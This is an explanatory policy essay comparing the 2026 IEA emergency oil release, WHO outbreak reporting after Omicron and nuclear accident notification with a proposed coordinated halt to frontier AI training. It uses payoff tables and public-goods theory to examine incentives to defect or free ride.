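# How oil releases, outbreak alerts and accident notifications differ from a coordinated halt to AI training

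## What a coordinated halt to AI training would ask of its members

A coordinated halt to AI training is an agreement by several states or companies to stop training more capable AI models for a time, each on condition that the others stop too. No such agreement exists, but support for one grew in 2026. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the AI company Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI development, and that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing it.

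Some people want to model a halt on crisis regimes, the standing international arrangements that take effect in an emergency. States already have them for oil shortages, epidemics and nuclear accidents. How far they can serve as models depends on what a halt would require of its members, which in turn depends on what training is.

### What training involves and what a halt would stop

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text and has it predict each next fragment. After each batch, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In later stages, the network attempts tasks such as writing code, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts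 the weights to make successful attempts more frequent. Developers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a file of weights, which the developer can copy and run as often as its supply of chips allows.

Few organisations can pay for this training. The petition's signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, all American companies, and the other main group of developers is Chinese. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat the contest as a game between two states because computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated. They expect more players would make a halt harder to achieve.

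Muhammad Amir, who argues against the serious proposal for a halt in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, describes it as a conditional slowdown at the frontier. Agreed risk thresholds would trigger it, it would cover only the most capable systems, and the handful of parties able to build those systems would verify it. Companies would stop the large training runs that produce a more capable successor, but they could still sell their existing models, train smaller ones and study safety.

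Some activities are borderline cases for a halt. The later, task-based stages of training can make an existing model a good deal more capable, so capabilities could still rise under a halt that covered only new models. And if the parties keep buying chips and researching better methods during the halt, they will be able to advance faster after it than they could before.

A halt does not remove the danger from models that already exist. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two rival firms whose joint risk of disaster depends on how far the best model has run ahead of safety work, regardless of how fast either firm is moving. A pause therefore leaves some risk in place until safety work catches up. If capability is ahead by a distance D and safety advances at rate g, where full-speed development has rate 1, catching up takes D/g. For example, if the lead equals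 six months of full-speed development and safety work moves half as fast, the pause has to last a year.

### Three crisis regimes and five comparisons

The International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of industrial countries formed after the 1973 oil embargo, requires its oil-importing members to hold emergency stocks. When a disruption takes enough supply off the market, the members can agree on a joint release, which the IEA calls a collective action.

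Under the International Health Regulations, states must report to the World Health Organization (WHO) any event that may amount to a public health emergency of international concern. The WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare one.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, concluded in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of an accident whose radioactive release may cross a border. The IAEA then passes the information on.

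Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, treats the health and nuclear regimes as coordination devices. Reporting deadlines create common knowledge while the facts are still uncertain, and a standard incident classification lets everyone interpret a warning without negotiating its meaning during a crisis. A halt would need both, but its members would also have to give up an activity they would gain from continuing.

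| | Oil release | Outbreak alert | Accident notification | Halt to AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a member gain by acting? | Usually: prices ease at home too | Often not: a report can bring travel and trade bans | Somewhat: help arrives, and so does blame | Hardly ever alone; together, if the danger is large enough |
| Is the danger visible and agreed? | Yes, in lost barrels and prices | Partly: early evidence is thin | Yes, once instruments detect radiation | No: experts and governments dispute it |
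| Do members cause the danger? | Rarely | Seldom, and not on purpose | Yes, by accident | Yes, by the work they profit from |
| How long does the action last? | Weeks or months | A report takes hours; an emergency can last years | Hours, then updates | Months or years |
| What if one member defects? | The others' barrels still count | Everyone loses warning time | Neighbours lose warning time | The defector may take the lead, and the danger remains |

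Of the crisis regimes, the health regime is most like a halt in who gains from compliance. A state that reports an outbreak suffers losses at once, while most of the benefit goes to other states. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett recalls that Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS secret while it spread abroad. They broke no legal duty, because the regulations then in force covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

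Still, a state that reports an outbreak does not usually depend on it for income, as AI developers and their investors depend on training. Axios puts the share of the stock market that depends on AI at roughly 40 per cent. Mengesha describes the resulting problem for AI safety measures in general, which is that everyone benefits a little while the few who must slow down bear the costs.

A halt can fail in two ways, which need different remedies. Free riding means benefiting from others' action without contributing, as a country does when it stays outside an agreement that others keep. Defection means breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes both in AI, where each party prefers that others bear the burden of safety, and a country may sign an agreement but continue the work through classified programmes or private companies.

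### Barrett's types of global public good

A global public good benefits every country, including those that did not help pay for it, and one country's use of it leaves no less for the rest. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts these goods by what their supply depends on. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduced his scheme and applied it to AI.

A *single best effort* good, such as deflecting an asteroid or suppressing an outbreak at its source, needs only one capable country or coalition. A *weakest link* good depends on the country that does least; one country that fails to eliminate a disease can prevent its eradication worldwide. An *aggregate effort* good, such as climate protection, depends on the sum of what everyone does. *Mutual restraint* requires countries not to do something, and Barrett's examples include the non-use of nuclear weapons and bans on nuclear testing. *Coordination*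 requires only that countries do the same thing, such as adopting one standard for measuring time. Enforcement is hard for mutual restraint and aggregate effort, and usually for weakest link goods, but not for coordination, because no country gains by using a different standard.

By these criteria an oil release is an aggregate effort, because the market responds to total barrels regardless of who supplies them. Outbreak alerts and accident notifications are weakest link goods. Only the country where the trouble starts can give the earliest warning, so the network is only as good as its least forthcoming member. Both also involve a good deal of coordination on common scales and deadlines. A halt to training is a case of mutual restraint, like the test bans. It is also partly a weakest link good, since one developer that carries on may be enough to produce the dangerous model. AI Impacts classes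 the technical problems of making AI safe, taken in isolation, as single best effort, because one party's solution could serve everybody.

A halt to AI training may not be a global public good. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, objects to its treatment of bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. He argues that the framework is appealing because everyone can recognise certain outcomes as beneficial whatever their moral commitments, and that these bans are not such outcomes. The same objection applies to a halt as long as serious people think the danger is small and the lost benefits are large. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether, as well as how, the framework helps with advanced AI.

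### A two-player example

A small calculation shows the difference between releasing oil and halting training. Two players each decide whether to act. Acting takes c from the player who acts and gives b to each player, including the one who acts. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each cell shows the payoff to one player, "you", and the other player faces the same payoffs.

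| | Both act | Only you act | Only the other acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil release: b = 1.5, c = 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Halt: b = 2, c = 3 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Halt: benefit of 4 only if both halt, c = 3 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with a gain of 2 for a lone continuer | 1 | −3 | 2 | 0 |

In the oil example, releasing is the better choice whatever the other player does. If the other player holds back, you get 0.5 by releasing and 0 by holding back. If the other player releases, you get 2 by releasing and 1.5 by holding back. An agreement helps with timing and quantities, but members need little persuading to keep it. Barrett makes the same point about goods that are either supplied or not in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods: if one country's own benefit exceeds the whole cost, someone will probably supply the good. The example overstates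 the incentive for small stockholders, whose few barrels hardly move the price and who have more reason to leave the job to others.

If instead b = 2 and c = 3, and both halt, each collects two benefits of 2 and pays 3, ending up with 1, which beats the 0 each gets if both continue. Yet each does better by continuing whatever the other does, getting 2 rather than 1 if the other halts and 0 rather than −1 if it doesn't. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever the cost of halting is more than the benefit to one player but less than the benefit to both together, that is, when b < c < 2b. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a similar table for the view that countries should race to build human-level AI. It cautions that only the ordering of the numbers matters, which is also true here.

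The second row assumes that each developer that halts removes its own share of the danger. Suppose instead that one developer continuing is enough to cause the danger, so that the benefit, now 4, arises only if both halt. If the other halts, you get 1 by halting and 0 by continuing, so you halt. If the other continues, you lose 3 by halting and nothing by continuing, so you continue. Halting together and continuing together are now both stable. A player who is unsure what the other will do will halt only if it thinks the chance of the other halting is above three in four, since 4 times that chance has to exceed the 3 lost by halting. This row fits well with Amir's objection for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that a freeze fails the moment one side suspects defection, and with the case for verification, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement.

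Now suppose a player who continues alone gains an advantage of 2, in market share or military power. If its rival halts, it gets 2 by continuing and 1 by halting, so the dilemma returns. Trust no longer helps, because even a player certain that its rival will halt does better by continuing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes on similar grounds that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work, because they don't change the payoffs.

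The payoffs can change, though, and the one that can change the most is the 4, which represents the danger that a joint halt averts. If it is 6, halting together is worth 3 to each side, more than the 2 from continuing alone, and a joint halt is stable again. The threshold is 5, the cost of halting plus the lone continuer's advantage, and both sides have to put the benefit above it. If one puts it at 6 and the other at 4, the less worried side continues whatever the other does, the more worried side expects this, and both continue. So the incentive problem depends on how large the more sceptical side *believes* the danger to be.

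More elaborate models show the same dependence, though the switch comes at different points. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), there is no dilemma if nothing goes wrong, because two players who always take the unsafe course earn 68 each, against 59 for two who always play safe. Racing together becomes worse than joint safety once the chance of losing everything passes about 13 per cent. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which wins by racing loses control of its system 15 per cent of the time, and they measure the harm from that loss relative to the value of a safe win. For two equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty, their formulas make racing the only stable outcome while the perceived harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, racing and a joint pause are both stable,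 and above that each side pauses whatever the other does. These thresholds deserve less confidence than the pattern, because the model is a one-shot game in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the 15 per cent comes from surveys of expert opinion.

Fudenberg and Koh find the same three zones in a game that runs over time, between firms that care only about profit. Restraint is easier to sustain over time because a firm that breaks ranks can expect its rival to start racing again. According to Barrett's Task Force chapter, such a threat works only if it hurts the defector enough and the party that carries it out is better off for doing so. Both conditions hold more easily between two countries than among many, which favours a halt among a handful of developers. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hide their progress for a while, because a defector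 then builds a longer lead before anyone responds.

Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which groups had to contribute enough in total to avoid a catastrophic threshold. Contributions collapsed when players did not know where the threshold was, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Oil importers seldom have this problem, because they can all see a shortage in the same market price.

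## The emergency oil release of March 2026

Every oil importer could see the 2026 shortage within days. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran then blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman that tankers use to leave the Persian Gulf. An average of 20 million barrels a day of crude oil and refined products crossed the strait in 2025, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, according to the IEA (2026). By 11 March exports through the strait had dropped below a tenth of their pre-war level. Ships had few other routes, and producers across the region were cutting output. World supply fell by more than 10 million barrels a day in March and the price of oil passed $100 a barrel, according to the World Economic Forum (2026), which cites IEA figures.

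### A decision in two days

The 1974 agreement requires each member to hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports, although some have at times fallen short. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes three ways to hold these stocks. The government can own the oil, a special agency can hold it, or the government can require refiners and importers to keep a minimum that they may sell only with its permission. Canada, Mexico and Norway are exempt from the 90-day requirement because they are net exporters.

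When a disruption occurs, the IEA's secretariat estimates the supply lost, the oil that companies hold in commercial storage, and the spare capacity that producers could bring into use quickly. If the gap is large enough to affect world markets significantly, the secretariat can recommend collective action. The consultation should take a couple of days, and each member then contributes in proportion to its share of the members' total oil consumption. Since 2002 the secretariat has run regular exercises in which national delegates practise this process on invented disruptions.

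In March 2026 the procedure worked about as designed. The IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, convened an extraordinary meeting of governments, which JPT's *IEA vows oil release to ease pressure from Middle East conflict* dates to 10 March. The next day all 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available. It was the sixth collective action since 1974 and more than twice the size of the previous record, the 182.7 million barrels released in two stages in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

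Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said the country would start releasing oil as early as 16 March rather than wait for the IEA's formal approval, according to the Reuters report in IENE's *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* (2026). Other members may have been less eager. An EU diplomat told Reuters before the announcement that the pressure for a release came mainly from the US government.

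### What each member pledged

Members then sent in national plans. Those in Asia and Oceania would release oil immediately and those in the Americas and Europe from the end of March, as the IEA (2026) reported in an update with figures for 15 March. The pledges added up to 426 million barrels, more than the agreed total. The largest, from a list that the IEA (2026) published soon afterwards, were these:

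| Member | Pledge (million barrels) | Share of total | Where the oil was to come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 172.2 | 40% | Government crude |
| Japan | 79.8 | 19% | 54.0 government crude, 25.8 refined products from industry |
| Canada | 23.6 | 6% | Extra production |
| South Korea | 22.5 | 5% | Not specified in March |
| Germany | 19.5 | 5% | Public stocks |
| France | 14.6 | 3% | Not specified in March |
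| United Kingdom | 14.0 | 3% | Obligated industry stocks |
| 23 other members | 80.0 | 19% | Mixed |

About two-thirds of the total was to come from public stocks and most of the rest from stocks that governments require industry to hold. The list gives no volume for Switzerland or the Slovak Republic, although both joined the unanimous decision. The pledges did not closely follow consumption. Japan's was almost half the size of the American one, though Japan uses far less than half as much oil. But Japan is unusually dependent on crude from the Middle East, as Xu (2026) points out in *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply*, so it had more to gain from a quick response.

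Each member also chose its own timing, and some were slow to act. South Korea acted on about half of its pledge at the end of May, when it cut the reserve its refiners must hold from 40 days of sales to 20. This freed 12 million barrels of the companies' oil, but the government had not yet drawn on its own stockpile, according to S&P Global's *South Korea eases refiners crude stockpiling mandate under IEA plan* (2026).

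### Deliveries and prices up to December

The United States expected to deliver its share in about 120 days, by the summer, but in mid-November it still had 37 million barrels to go. By then the members together had released 349 million barrels, and they planned to release another 71 million by the end of February 2027. That would bring the total to about 420 million, as the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *من يعيد ملء احتياطيات النفط؟* (2026) ("Who refills the oil reserves?") reported. Members had not agreed on a seventh collective action, so the oil they released in the autumn, amid much political debate, was still part of the March one.

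Oil prices fell and rose again in the meantime. Brent crude, the international benchmark, traded at about $85 in July, according to Al-Monitor's *Oil prices climb to $85 as US-Iran attacks intensify, Hormuz traffic stalls* (2026). It rose above $110 in October, when traders feared the war would escalate, and fell by about 20 per cent in November as Gulf producers found ways to ship more oil. Khaleej Times' *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026) reports that it stood at about $95 on 2 December, after renewed attacks on tankers.

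It is hard to tell from these prices how much the release helped without knowing what oil would have cost otherwise. The price rose by nearly 4 per cent on 11 March as attacks on ships continued. The oil analyst Gary Ross told Reuters that traders had already priced in the announcement. If so, some of its effect came before that day. Birol said the following week that the release had helped restrain the increase. Neither man quantified the effect, and the IEA, in its general account of earlier releases, says only that their contribution was evident at the time.

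Hürriyet Daily News' *Europe turns to reserves as diesel supplies tighten* (2026) reports one estimate for diesel. In October, Alan Gelder of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie thought a large release of European reserves could lower pump prices by 0.10 to 0.15 euros a litre, or 4 to 7 per cent of the average EU price of 2.24 euros at the time. This is one analyst's forecast with no published method, and Gelder added that any further release "only buys time" as long as world diesel production falls short of demand.

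The 400 million barrels that IEA members agreed to release would replace 20 days of traffic through the strait, at 20 million barrels a day. Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026) gives 26 days, because it counts only crude. The world lost only part of that traffic, but the loss lasted much longer than 20 days. According to the IEA figures in Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), world supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, or about 1.7 billion barrels in total. Members had released roughly 330 million barrels by mid-October, which is about 1.5 million a day, or a fifth of the shortfall.

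Lower consumption covered more of the shortfall. World demand was 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier in the second quarter and 3.8 million lower in the third. Some of the drop was in fuel and petrochemical feedstock that the Gulf could not ship, and much of the rest came from people and firms who found oil too expensive. So the largest adjustment came through higher prices, without any agreement on who should use less.

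### Who pays for a release

A government that releases its own stock sells oil it already has, usually at a high price, and buys replacements later. If it sells 10 million barrels at $100 and refills at $85, it ends up with $150 million and a full reserve. If it sells the same amount at $85 in July and refills at $95 in December, it loses $100 million. The United States has avoided most of this risk by lending oil rather than selling it. Companies have contracted to return 55 million barrels in exchange for the first 45.2 million, according to Head Topics' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة تنذر بفائض نفطي وضخ 71 مليون برميل من المخزونات* (2026), so the reserve should eventually gain almost 10 million barrels.

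The larger expense comes in years without a disruption, when somebody has to buy the oil, store it and maintain the tanks. A release also leaves members with less protection against the next disruption. IEA members' publicly held emergency stocks fell from more than 1.2 billion barrels in March to about 1.1 billion in October. In mid-October the US reserve held 282.7 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982, and the remaining planned deliveries could reduce it to about 243 million, according to UA.News' *IEA accelerates oil reserve release amid tight diesel market* (2026). The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had already warned that the reserve needed more and more repairs and had no long-term plan.

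Members can wait some time before refilling their stocks. In October 2022, when most of that year's releases had reached the market, an IEA director said that the governing board was still advising members not to rebuild their stocks and that the 90-day duty remained suspended (Hellenic Shipping News, *IEA's collective oil stock release remains active, no plans for extra release*, 2022). Members will probably do most of the refilling for the 2026 release in 2027 or later. The IEA expects supply to exceed demand by about 3.8 million barrels a day in 2027 (Business Standard, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*, 2026). If the forecast holds, replacement oil should be cheaper.

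Every importer gains from a lower oil price, including those that release nothing. China, the largest importer of crude, and India are IEA associates and have no duty to hold stocks or release them in a collective action. They could even undo part of a release by buying the extra oil for their own reserves, so the IEA consults large non-members during a disruption about whether they would refrain from stockpiling. Stockpiling was not a serious problem in 2026 because China cut its crude imports sharply. Free riding also does less harm to a release than to a halt, as the first row of the payoff example showed.

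### The quarrel over diesel

Members' interests matched well in March but less well in October. By then the worst shortage was in diesel, because the wars in Iran and Ukraine had damaged refineries as well as interrupting shipping. American diesel prices reached a record $6.50 a gallon in late September. The EU was paying about 41 per cent more than before the war, but it had 36 million tonnes of diesel in emergency storage, enough for about two months.

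President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other governments put more diesel on the market. On 2 October the G7 countries agreed to release up to 100 million barrels of crude and diesel over four months and not to restrict energy exports to one another. Mint's *Diesel Diplomacy! Trump says Europe will release 'massive amount' of diesel* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called on allies to "match their commitments with action".

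Little of this was new oil. Five days later the IEA said that about 100 million barrels from the March pledges had yet to reach the market, and JPMorgan analysts concluded that the G7 had mostly promised to deliver those barrels sooner, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026). EU governments took the same view, and the European Commission insisted on staying within the March total. Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten* reports that Birol wrote to members before the 15 October board meeting to ask even those that had met their pledges whether they could release more diesel. At the end of the month eleven European countries promised 20.5 million barrels of diesel by the end of January.

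The Europeans were understandably cautious because they had a winter ahead, no quick way to refine more diesel, and a stock that would be worth more to them if things got worse. Releasing it would also lower prices for American drivers, but only Europe would lose the protection. In the payoff example the cost of acting, c, is fixed, but the cost of releasing oil rises as the stock runs down. A regime that serves each member's interest in the second week of a crisis may therefore need outside pressure in the eighth month. In this case the pressure was a threat to withhold fuel, the oil market's nearest equivalent to defection. Russia and China, which were not bound by the G7's promise, did restrict their exports that autumn.

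The purpose of the regime also came under strain. The emergency system exists to replace lost supply, and the IEA's rules describe it as unsuitable for "price intervention". Al Bayan attributes the October deal to the Trump administration's wish for cheaper fuel before the midterm elections on 3 November. By the middle of November members were releasing oil faster than in September, while the IEA forecast a surplus for the quarter. Diesel was still short, and the schedule included about 15 million barrels of it, so the faster release made more sense than it seems. But the episode shows that members can disagree about what counts as an emergency even when they see the same prices.

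### Using less oil

Under the 1974 agreement, members must also be able to cut their own consumption, which is harder than releasing stocks. Article 5, in the treaty text hosted by the University of Oregon, requires each country to have a programme of measures for this ready at all times. The IEA's *Demand Restraint Measures* describes possible measures ranging from encouraging people to share cars to rationing fuel or banning driving. In a severe shortage, members must make these cuts and share the remaining oil, but they have never triggered this mechanism.

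In 2026 the IEA suggested, among other things, that countries lower their motorway speed limits by at least 10 kilometres an hour. It estimated that this could cut the oil use of a country's private cars by 1 to 6 per cent.

South Korea, which imports about 70 per cent of its crude from the Middle East, was the clearest case of compulsion among the members, though only for the public sector. From 25 March public employees had to leave their cars at home on one weekday in five. On 8 April the government tightened this to every other day, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Reorganizing Carpools and Renting Cars* (2026). The scheme was voluntary for everyone else, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't may expand vehicle rationing to private sector if fuel prices rise* (2026) reports that the finance minister said the government might make it compulsory if oil reached $120 to $130 a barrel.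 The government expected the original public-sector rule to save about 3,000 barrels a day, according to New Kerala's *South Korea Enforces 5-Day Car Ban for Public Sector Amid Oil Crisis* (2026). At that rate, South Korea would take twenty years to save as much oil as it had pledged from its stocks.

Stricter rules were more common outside the IEA. In March, Sri Lanka required drivers to register for fuel through a QR-code system. Slovenia, an EU country that does not belong to the IEA, limited private motorists to 50 litres a day and businesses and farmers to 200. These limits had little to do with saving oil. Drivers from Austria were crossing the border to buy Slovenia's cheaper regulated fuel, and the prime minister said the warehouses were full, according to News On AIR's *Slovenia Becomes First EU Country to Introduce Fuel Rationing Amid Energy Disruptions* (2026). In June, India limited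 diesel to 200 litres per customer per day to stop bulk buyers from exploiting the low price at filling stations.

Most governments spent money to keep fuel affordable instead. *Iran war analysis* (Gabbatiss, 2026) surveyed 60 countries in early April and found that at least 28 had cut fuel taxes, including the IEA members Italy and Australia, and another 17 had capped prices, including Mexico and Poland. Only 23 of the 185 measures aimed to limit transport use. *Leaders scramble to curb rising fuel prices* (Rao, 2026) reports that some 90 countries had introduced some form of support by September. The OECD's *From energy shocks to stronger resilience* (2026) warns that broad tax cuts and subsidies weaken the incentive to save energy, so some IEA members were adding oil to the market while their tax policy encouraged people to use it.

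Cutting consumption is the duty in the oil regime that most resembles a halt to AI training, since each member gives something up and the others share the benefit. Members relied on it very little during what the IEA called the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market, though nobody disputed that it was happening. One can defend them, since they still had large stocks, prices were already reducing demand, and a driving ban is a clumsy way to save oil.

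### Adding supply and withholding it

IEA members agreed to treat the closure of the strait as a shock from outside their system, although one of them, the United States, had launched the attacks that led to it, together with Israel. The IEA said repeatedly that the most important factor was the return of regular shipping through the strait, but its emergency system had no means of bringing that about. The agency asked the United States for 172 million barrels of oil but not for a ceasefire. A halt to AI training would require asking members to stop their own activity, because that activity is the source of the danger.

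In the oil trade, a producers' quota is the closer parallel to a halt in AI training. OPEC+, made up of the exporters' organisation OPEC and allies such as Russia, agrees on limits to members' output to keep the price up. Each member can gain by exceeding its limit, which is the same incentive as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, using invented prices, that a country with a quota of 4 million barrels a day secretly pumps 4.4 million, and that the extra oil lowers the price from $90 to $87. Its daily revenue rises from $360 million to about $383 million. The whole group produced about 41.2 million barrels a day in October 2026, so the other members would lose $3 on each of some 37 million barrels, or about $112 million a day.

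The year 2026 was a poor test of whether OPEC+ members keep to their quotas, because the war prevented several of them from shipping all they could produce. Output in October was still only 97 per cent of the pre-war level. Quotas became a problem again as soon as a surplus was in sight. International Business Times' *Oil Prices Jump Over $1 as Tanker Attacks and Mine Claims* reports that the group failed to settle its 2027 output policy at the end of November because Iraq held up an assessment of members' production capacity. Countries with more recognised capacity can claim larger quotas. Three sources told Reuters that Iraq was considering leaving OPEC over a related dispute with Saudi Arabia, but Iraq denied that it was.

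A halt would be harder to keep than a quota in at least two respects. A producer that cuts output gets a higher price for the oil it still sells, and the oil it leaves in the ground remains available for later. A developer that stops training might also earn more from its existing models for a while, if its rivals stop too. But the main benefit of a halt is avoiding a disaster, which brings in no revenue, and a developer cannot save its lead for later while a rival keeps training.

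## Outbreak alerts and the travel bans after Omicron

Unlike a release of oil, a report of an outbreak often harms the country that makes it, because other governments may shut out its people and goods. The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every state, are meant to secure such reports anyway. WHO's members adopted the current version in 2005, after SARS, and it took effect in 2007.

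### From a local case to a global alert

When doctors or laboratories find something worrying, the national authorities have 48 hours to assess it against four criteria: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If it meets at least two, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, require notification in every case. Oddly, the fourth criterion makes the likelihood of restrictions against a state a reason for it to report.

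WHO can ask a government to verify rumours, press stories and informal reports from laboratories without waiting for an official notification, and the government must give a first answer within 24 hours.

The regulations define a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC, as an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. An Emergency Committee of outside experts advises the Director-General on whether to declare one, but its advice is not binding. If the affected state agrees, the Director-General can declare an emergency before consulting the committee. Health Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat* reports that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who has led WHO since 2017, did this for the first time on 17 May 2026, over an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.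 The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

An emergency declaration comes with non-binding temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless WHO's Director-General renews them. A state may take stricter measures if it bases them on scientific evidence. If these measures keep travellers out or delay them for more than a day, the state must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider, but it cannot penalise a state that ignores the request or hides an outbreak.

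WHO's members amended the regulations on 1 June 2024. The main addition is a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". This is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that has spread widely within many countries or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also exceed, or threaten to exceed, what their health systems can handle, cause or threaten substantial social and economic disruption, and need rapid, equitable and enhanced international action. Members also promised better financing and fairer access to vaccines and medicines, but they gave WHO no new power over states that conceal outbreaks or close borders against its advice.

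Under the amendment procedure, a state consents unless it objects. WHO sent out the text on 19 September 2024, and governments had ten months to object, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament. The amendments took effect a year after that notification. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, as New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports. Israel also rejected the amendments. So did Italy, although the European Union (2025) had invited its members to accept the text without reservations wherever it touched EU law. States that rejected the amendments remain bound by the older version.

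### South Africa's report and the response

In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana found a coronavirus variant with unusually many mutations. South Africa immediately reported it to WHO.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | South Africa reports the variant to WHO |
| 25 November | South African scientists announce it publicly; that evening the UK says it will stop flights from six southern African countries |
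| 26 November | WHO names the variant Omicron and cautions against hasty travel measures; EU governments agree to suspend travel from seven countries, and the United States announces a ban covering eight |
| 28 November | WHO counts 56 countries with travel measures aimed at Omicron |
| 30 November | WHO advises against blanket bans; the Netherlands says it has found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November |
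| 15 December | The UK removes the last African countries from its red list |
| 31 December | The United States lifts its ban |

The first ban came about a day after the report. Israel and Japan went further than most countries and closed their borders to all foreigners. Of the eight countries on the American list, only South Africa and Botswana had confirmed any Omicron cases when the White House announced the ban. The other six were included because they were nearby.

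South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in sequencing viruses. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the bans "travel apartheid". WHO objected that they would not stop the variant spreading and would discourage countries from sharing data.

Firm estimates of the cost are scarce. A survey by Fedhasa, the South African hospitality association, put cancelled bookings at roughly 1 billion rand, or about $60 million, within days of the bans. That figure may overstate the losses from the bans, because the industry was lobbying to have them lifted and travellers would have cancelled some trips anyway once a new wave began. But it also leaves out neighbouring countries, lost wages and later trips. Older outbreaks give an idea of how large such losses can be. Cash and Narasimhan, writing in WHO's *Bulletin* in 2000, put Peru's losses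 from cholera in 1991 at about $770 million and India's from plague in 1994 at around $2 billion.

Governments that closed their borders in November 2021 had some reason to, because nobody yet knew how dangerous Omicron was and a few days' delay might have allowed time for booster vaccinations. But the Dutch samples show that the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it, so the delay was probably short. Any benefit went to the governments that imposed bans, while the harm fell on southern Africa and on anyone who would need the next early warning.

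### How a penalty affects reporting

South Africa knew that reporting a new variant could bring travel restrictions, because the UK had kept it on its red list until October 2021 over an earlier one. It still reported Omicron within days. Its scientists also shared sequences in an open international database, so its government could hardly have hidden the variant, though some other governments could hide one more easily.

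*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models the decision to report as a game in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and other countries decide how to react to what it reveals. In a simplified version with invented numbers, reporting costs the country 10 in lost trade and tourism and brings help worth 3, a net loss of 7. If the government stays silent and others find out anyway, the country loses the 10, gets no help, and loses another 4 because nobody trusts it. The expected loss from silence is therefore 14 times the chance of discovery, so the government does better by reporting only if that chance is above one half.

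If other countries cut their restrictions by half, a country that reports loses 5 and ends up 2 worse off overall, while one that stays silent and is discovered loses 9. The government then reports if the chance of discovery is above 2 in 9, or about 22 per cent.

Trade restrictions can also encourage reporting. Suppose that trading partners restrict trade with a country they merely suspect of having an outbreak, and the country loses 3 even if they never discover one. If the original restrictions stay the same, reporting is now the better choice when the chance of discovery is above 4 in 11, or 36 per cent, rather than above 50 per cent. Malani and Laxminarayan find more generally that restrictions based on fear of an *undetected* outbreak encourage disclosure because silence no longer protects the country. They also find that better detection technology may not lead to more reporting. A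 more reliable test makes a positive report more believable, so a country loses more trade by disclosing it, much as South Africa complained.

The best evidence that governments behave this way comes from meningitis reports. In *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) used reports to WHO from 54 African countries and two changes in the consequences of reporting. After an outbreak at the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, and countries with known meningitis had reason to fear that officials would single out their citizens. In 1996, WHO and its partners began to reward reporting by supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic.

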